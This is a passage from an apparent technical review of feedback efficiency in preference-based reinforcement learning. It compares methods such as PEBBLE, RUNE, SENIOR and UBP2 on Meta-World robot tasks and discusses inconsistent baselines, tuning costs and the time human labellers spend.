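A program can also send hard pairs to a more reliable labeller. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a small, fast model labels most pairs by how well the images match a description of the task. The method, ROVED, accepts a label if it roughly agrees with the reward model and reverses it if the reward model gives it less than a 0.1% chance of being right. ROVED sends some of the pairs in between to the more reliable labeller.

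On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED generally matched PEBBLE with 50 to 80% fewer queries to the reliable labeller. The budgets ran to thousands of queries, so that labeller was presumably a scripted teacher, which can answer any question. A person might do no better than the small model on the difficult pairs. Ghosh and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the labeller on a few tasks, and ROVED still halved the number of queries.

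People can also answer better if they know what to look for. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that has learned from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected one aspect of the task, such as keeping a coffee cup away from a person. Before each query, the robot asks the labeller to focus on that aspect.

In a study with 12 participants and ten queries per task, these explanations led to better learned rewards, made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload. The robot was told which aspect the teacher had neglected, so the study did not test whether it could work this out. Some participants also wanted to weigh all the aspects together, and simulations suggest they were right to. When the robot asked only about one neglected aspect, the learned reward improved at first but later got worse, because the answers did not show how much that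 aspect mattered compared with the others.

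## How much feedback is saved, and where the gaps are

Most of the savings described so far are measured against PEBBLE, so they depend on how well each research group got PEBBLE to work. PEBBLE's results vary widely on Door Open, a common Meta-World task in this field. With a scripted teacher and 2,000 queries, it succeeded 90% of the time in the RUNE experiments of Liang and colleagues but only 28.8% in the STAIR experiments of Luan and colleagues. In the SENIOR experiments of Ni and colleagues, it reached 60% with 1,000 queries.

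### One baseline, three results

The settings listed in the three papers suggest some reasons:

| | RUNE experiments | STAIR experiments | SENIOR experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE*'s success rate | 90% | 28.8% | 60% |
| Feedback budget | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Selection rule | Disagreement | Disagreement | Entropy |
| Queries per session | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Steps between sessions | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
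| Steps until the budget runs out | about 400,000 | about 200,000 | about 500,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Runs | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The selection rule cannot explain the gap between the RUNE and STAIR experiments, because both groups used disagreement. Both also used the same number of runs, and all three figures appear to be success rates at the end of training.

The query schedule is a more likely cause. If a robot arm first opens the door after 250,000 steps, the labeller can see this under the RUNE schedule but not under the STAIR schedule, which has used all 2,000 queries by then. Ni and colleagues made only ten queries at a time, so they kept collecting answers for about 500,000 steps. This may be why *PEBBLE* did better in their experiments with 1,000 queries than in the STAIR experiments with 2,000.

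Other settings differ too. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, was a third as large in the STAIR experiments. Ni and colleagues trained for a million steps, while Liang and colleagues show the length of training only in their graphs. The groups may also have used different versions of Meta-World's reward functions. None of the three papers varies these settings one at a time, so it is unclear how much each one affects the results.

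The schedule also makes it harder to tell feedback efficiency from sample efficiency. Liang and colleagues note that they stopped asking for preferences earlier in training when the budget was smaller. A method that reaches the door sooner can then seem to need fewer answers because it needs fewer steps before the answers stop. Liang and colleagues avoided this in their Window Close test by spreading every budget over the same number of steps, so that test is better evidence of a feedback saving than most of their other results.

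### Why the savings cannot be compared

*PEBBLE* needed 2,000 queries to reach 90% on Door Open in the RUNE experiments and an estimated 8,200 in the STAIR experiments, interpolated from its results there. This roughly four-fold difference between laboratories, for the same method, is as large as the four-fold saving that Ni and colleagues report for SENIOR.

STAIR reached 77.8% with 2,000 queries, less than *PEBBLE* had reached with 2,000 in the RUNE experiments, even though STAIR did far better than *PEBBLE* when the same group ran both. So nobody can rank STAIR, SENIOR and RUNE by the savings their papers report, or multiply those savings to predict what a combination would achieve.

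Researchers also change the methods they compare against. Luan and colleagues removed the step in QPA that cuts labelled segments into extra training examples, because the other methods in their comparison didn't have it. Ni and colleagues kept the step.

Scripted teachers with the same name can behave differently in different papers. Driss and colleagues cite *B-Pref*'s Equal teacher as the model for theirs, but when two segments earn similar rewards, their teacher picks a winner at random instead of reporting a tie, which makes its feedback less useful.

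### Final success and average success

With 5,000 queries on Sweep Into, RUNE succeeded 90% of the time in the original paper by Liang and colleagues but scored 35.5 in the UBP2 experiments of Nabail and colleagues. Much of this gap may arise because the first paper reports final success, while the second averages success over training.

Nabail and colleagues also use the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. With five runs, this largely ignores a single unusual one:

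| Five runs | Ordinary mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| Four successes, one failure | 80% | 100% |
| One success, four failures | 20% | 0% |

The interquartile mean makes a comparison less sensitive to luck, but it can hide how reliable a method is. If *PEBBLE*'s 80% on Door Close came from four successes and one failure, its interquartile mean would be 100%, and RUNE's lead on that task would disappear.

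Entropy selection averaged only 0.1% on Door Open in the UBP2 experiments, but one run may have succeeded while the others failed. The standard error at the end of training was 20 percentage points, exactly what one success in five runs would give. That possible success and the one failure on Door Close matter to a user who can train only once.

### Feedback spent on tuning

A feedback budget covers one training run, but researchers often run a method several times to find good settings. The published results for RUNE and SENIOR use the best of three decay rates for the exploration bonus. On Door Lock, trying all three rates with new queries each time would take 750 queries instead of 250, which would reduce SENIOR's four-fold saving to about 1.3-fold.

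The true number of queries needed could be lower, because a reward model can learn from answers about another agent's behaviour, though those answers may be less useful because they don't concern what the current agent does. The number could also be higher. Ni and colleagues used five runs in their main experiments, and if the SENIOR policy they tested on a real door was the best of five, finding it took 5,000 queries, not 1,000.

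UBP2 has a different setting to tune, the length of its plans. Nabail and colleagues used 7 steps on seven tasks and 11 on the other three, and published scores for both lengths on five tasks:

| Task | UBP2, 7 steps | UBP2, 11 steps | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 97.8 | 96.3 | 91.5 |
| Window Close | 93.1 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| Handle Press | 93.4 | 86.1 | 84.5 |
| Sweep Into | 36.4 | 15.0 | 35.5 |
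| Drawer Open | 77.7 | 71.5 | 35.9 |
| Average | 79.7 | 72.1 | 66.5 |

With the worse length, UBP2's average lead over RUNE on these tasks falls from about 13 points to 6, so about half of its advantage depends on choosing the right length. On Hammer, where the budget is 10,000 queries, trying both lengths would take 20,000.

Researchers can choose settings easily because the simulator records how often each agent succeeds. A person teaching a real robot has no such score. For a task like opening a door, they could count the trained agents' successes, but comparing three settings, with five agents trained on each and 20 attempts per agent, would mean watching 300 attempts. For a task like walking gracefully, they would have to compare the agents' behaviour, which takes more queries.

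Tuning matters less if the same settings work on new tasks, because the user then tunes only once. Researchers could check this by choosing settings on some tasks and testing them unchanged on others.

### Exploration and selection are rarely separated

RUNE's original experiments changed only the exploration bonus and tested at least two feedback budgets on each task, so they remain the most direct evidence that exploration saves queries. SENIOR and UBP2 also change how queries are selected, and their papers test the two changes separately only at each task's main budget.

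Comparisons between older methods can have the same problem. In the SENIOR experiments, PEBBLE chose its queries by entropy and RUNE by disagreement, so the difference in their results doesn't isolate the effect of RUNE's bonus. SENIOR also describes entropy selection as choosing segments whose states are far apart, while B-Pref uses the term for choosing pairs whose outcome is hard to predict.

The same paper contains a cleaner test of RUNE's bonus, because MRN, the other base method, used disagreement both with and without it:

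| Task | MRN | MRN with RUNE's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 60% | 76% |
| Window Close | 66% | 80% |
| Handle Press | 62% | 76% |
| Window Open | 44% | 78% |
| Door Open | 38% | 42% |
| Door Unlock | 52% | 66% |

The bonus raised success on all six tasks, by 16 points on average. This is the best independent support for RUNE, even though Ni and colleagues again reported the best of several decay rates. The result doesn't show how many queries the bonus saves, because the versions with and without it had the same query budget on each task.

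### When active selection does not beat random queries

Zhou and Biyik compared three rules for selecting queries with random selection, using five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Only expected information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five. Disagreement and entropy each did worse than random with at least one, so a selection rule that works with one kind of reward model may fail with another.

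Nabail and colleagues compared UBP2's selection rule with disagreement and entropy, and UBP2's rule performed best. They did not include random queries in the comparison, so their results don't show whether disagreement and entropy are better than choosing queries at random.

The best rule can also depend on how many labels are collected, so comparing rules at only one label count can be misleading. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares rules on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, with 50 labels per round and 50 repetitions. D-optimal design, which picks comparisons that cover the possible differences between responses as evenly as possible, did well early on but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but later overtook it, reaching about the same accuracy as the paper's own method, which combines the two ideas and did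 best overall.

For language models, Oh and colleagues found that random pairs remained competitive with a 7-billion-parameter model and three versions of GPT-5 as judges. This makes it less likely that poor labels explain their negative result. However, they tested only one active method, and larger models may behave differently.

The paper's evidence on whether active selection prevents collapse is less clear. With the safety reward model Beaver as the judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The paper describes this as a benefit of active selection, but its abstract reports no significant advantage in preventing collapse. Both statements may be fair, because the loss under random selection varied by about 16 points between runs.

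### Few people answer throughout training

RUNE, SENIOR and UBP2 all learned from scripted teachers. Studies with human labellers are usually small, and the labellers are often the researchers themselves. In the CLARIFY experiments, for example, the labellers were Mu and colleagues, who already knew the tasks.

Studies that recruit participants tend to ask them very few questions. In *CRED* (2026), which tests a way of designing more informative queries, each participant answered six queries per task, and the researchers limited the number of methods to avoid tiring them. The instructions also told participants which trade-offs to make, so the researchers could compare the learned reward with a known answer. Merker and colleagues similarly began by showing participants three examples of good behaviour. Such studies measure how well people can communicate a given goal, which may be easier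 than working out what they want.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study in which five volunteers labelled queries for whole training runs. The screen showed each segment's true reward to help with close decisions. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers still preferred the segment with the lower reward because the higher-reward one looked clumsy or indirect. A scripted teacher would have chosen the higher-reward segment. The displayed rewards may have influenced other answers, and a person teaching a real robot would not have them.

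A larger study, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), used feedback from 50 people who each guided an agent for five or ten minutes, depending on the game, before it continued learning without them. It reports separate results for all 50 people and for the 15 with the best scores on cognitive tests, which helps show how much the method depends on the labeller. But the participants gave live ratings instead of answering chosen queries, so the study can't show whether better exploration or query selection would have saved them time.

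Labelling time partly explains why larger human tests are rare. Repeating RUNE's Door Open comparison with people would take 60,000 answers, since each of the two methods needs five runs at a budget of 2,000 queries and five at 4,000. At three to five seconds per answer, that is 50 to 83 hours of labelling. Comparing two methods at SENIOR's budget of 250 queries, with five runs each, would take only 2,500 answers, or about two to three and a half hours, so a human test of the newer methods should be feasible.

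### Counting queries instead of time

Some queries can take people much longer to answer than others. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people designed signals for a robot, either by answering queries or by searching through possible behaviours. Each query took 27 seconds on average, compared with the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues measured for short video clips. At 27 seconds each, 2,000 queries would take 15 hours.

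In the same study, trying out a behaviour while searching took only nine seconds, but people tried so many that they spent 654 seconds searching and 415 answering queries. Quicker interactions therefore don't always save time overall.

A query can also yield more than one answer. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watch two videos of a robot and compare them on several criteria. This takes less time per label than asking for one overall preference, because people watch the videos only once for all the criteria. Suppose watching takes 20 seconds and each judgement takes 4. A single label then takes 24 seconds, while five labels from the same pair take 40 seconds, or 8 each.

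*Beyond Labels* (2026) chooses queries by how much information they should provide per second. The researchers measured how long people took to rank images or pick the best one from a set, and found that the time grew with the size of the set. Suppose one query would provide 0.8 bits in ten seconds and another 0.5 bits in four. The first would provide more information per query, but the method would choose the second because it would provide 0.125 bits per second instead of 0.08.

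People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, so their response times can be informative. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses both the choice and the response time, and learned image preferences significantly better than methods that used the choice alone. The standard Meta-World experiments can't test this idea because ordinary scripted teachers have no realistic response times.

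Query counts also leave out the time a person spends waiting. In the SENIOR experiments, the 1,000 queries on Door Open were split into 100 sessions of ten. A person would spend less than a minute answering in each session, then wait for the robot to take another 5,000 steps. Larger batches would interrupt the person less often, but the queries would be based on an older reward model.

### Hard tasks

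UBP2 scored only 29.9 on Hammer and 36.4 on Sweep Into, but these scores are averages over training and may understate how good the finished agents were. The Sweep Into score probably does, since RUNE and STAIR each reached about 90% on that task by the end of training in their own papers.

The Hammer task is stronger evidence of a remaining problem. RUNE and MRN did even worse, and the best reduced version of UBP2 scored only 38.2, with a standard error of about 23 points. A person would need 8 to 14 hours to answer 10,000 queries, a lot of work for one short single-arm task. Publishing final success rates alongside the averages would show whether the agents eventually learn to use the hammer or still fail in most runs.

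### When to stop asking

RUNE, STAIR, SENIOR and UBP2 all stop collecting preferences when a preset budget runs out, whether or not the agent still needs them. On Door Open, STAIR already succeeded every time with 5,000 queries, so another 5,000, which would take a person four to seven hours to answer, could not raise its success rate. If the budget is too small, UBP2 stops planning optimistically before the agent has found a way to do the task.

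A user could instead set aside some answers to random pairs and stop when the reward model predicts them well enough. But these answers also take time to collect, and a small number gives only a rough estimate. If the model predicts 45 of 50 answers correctly, its true accuracy could easily be 8 points higher or lower. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee a good policy, as Zhou and Biyik found, so the user would also need to check what the agent does before stopping.
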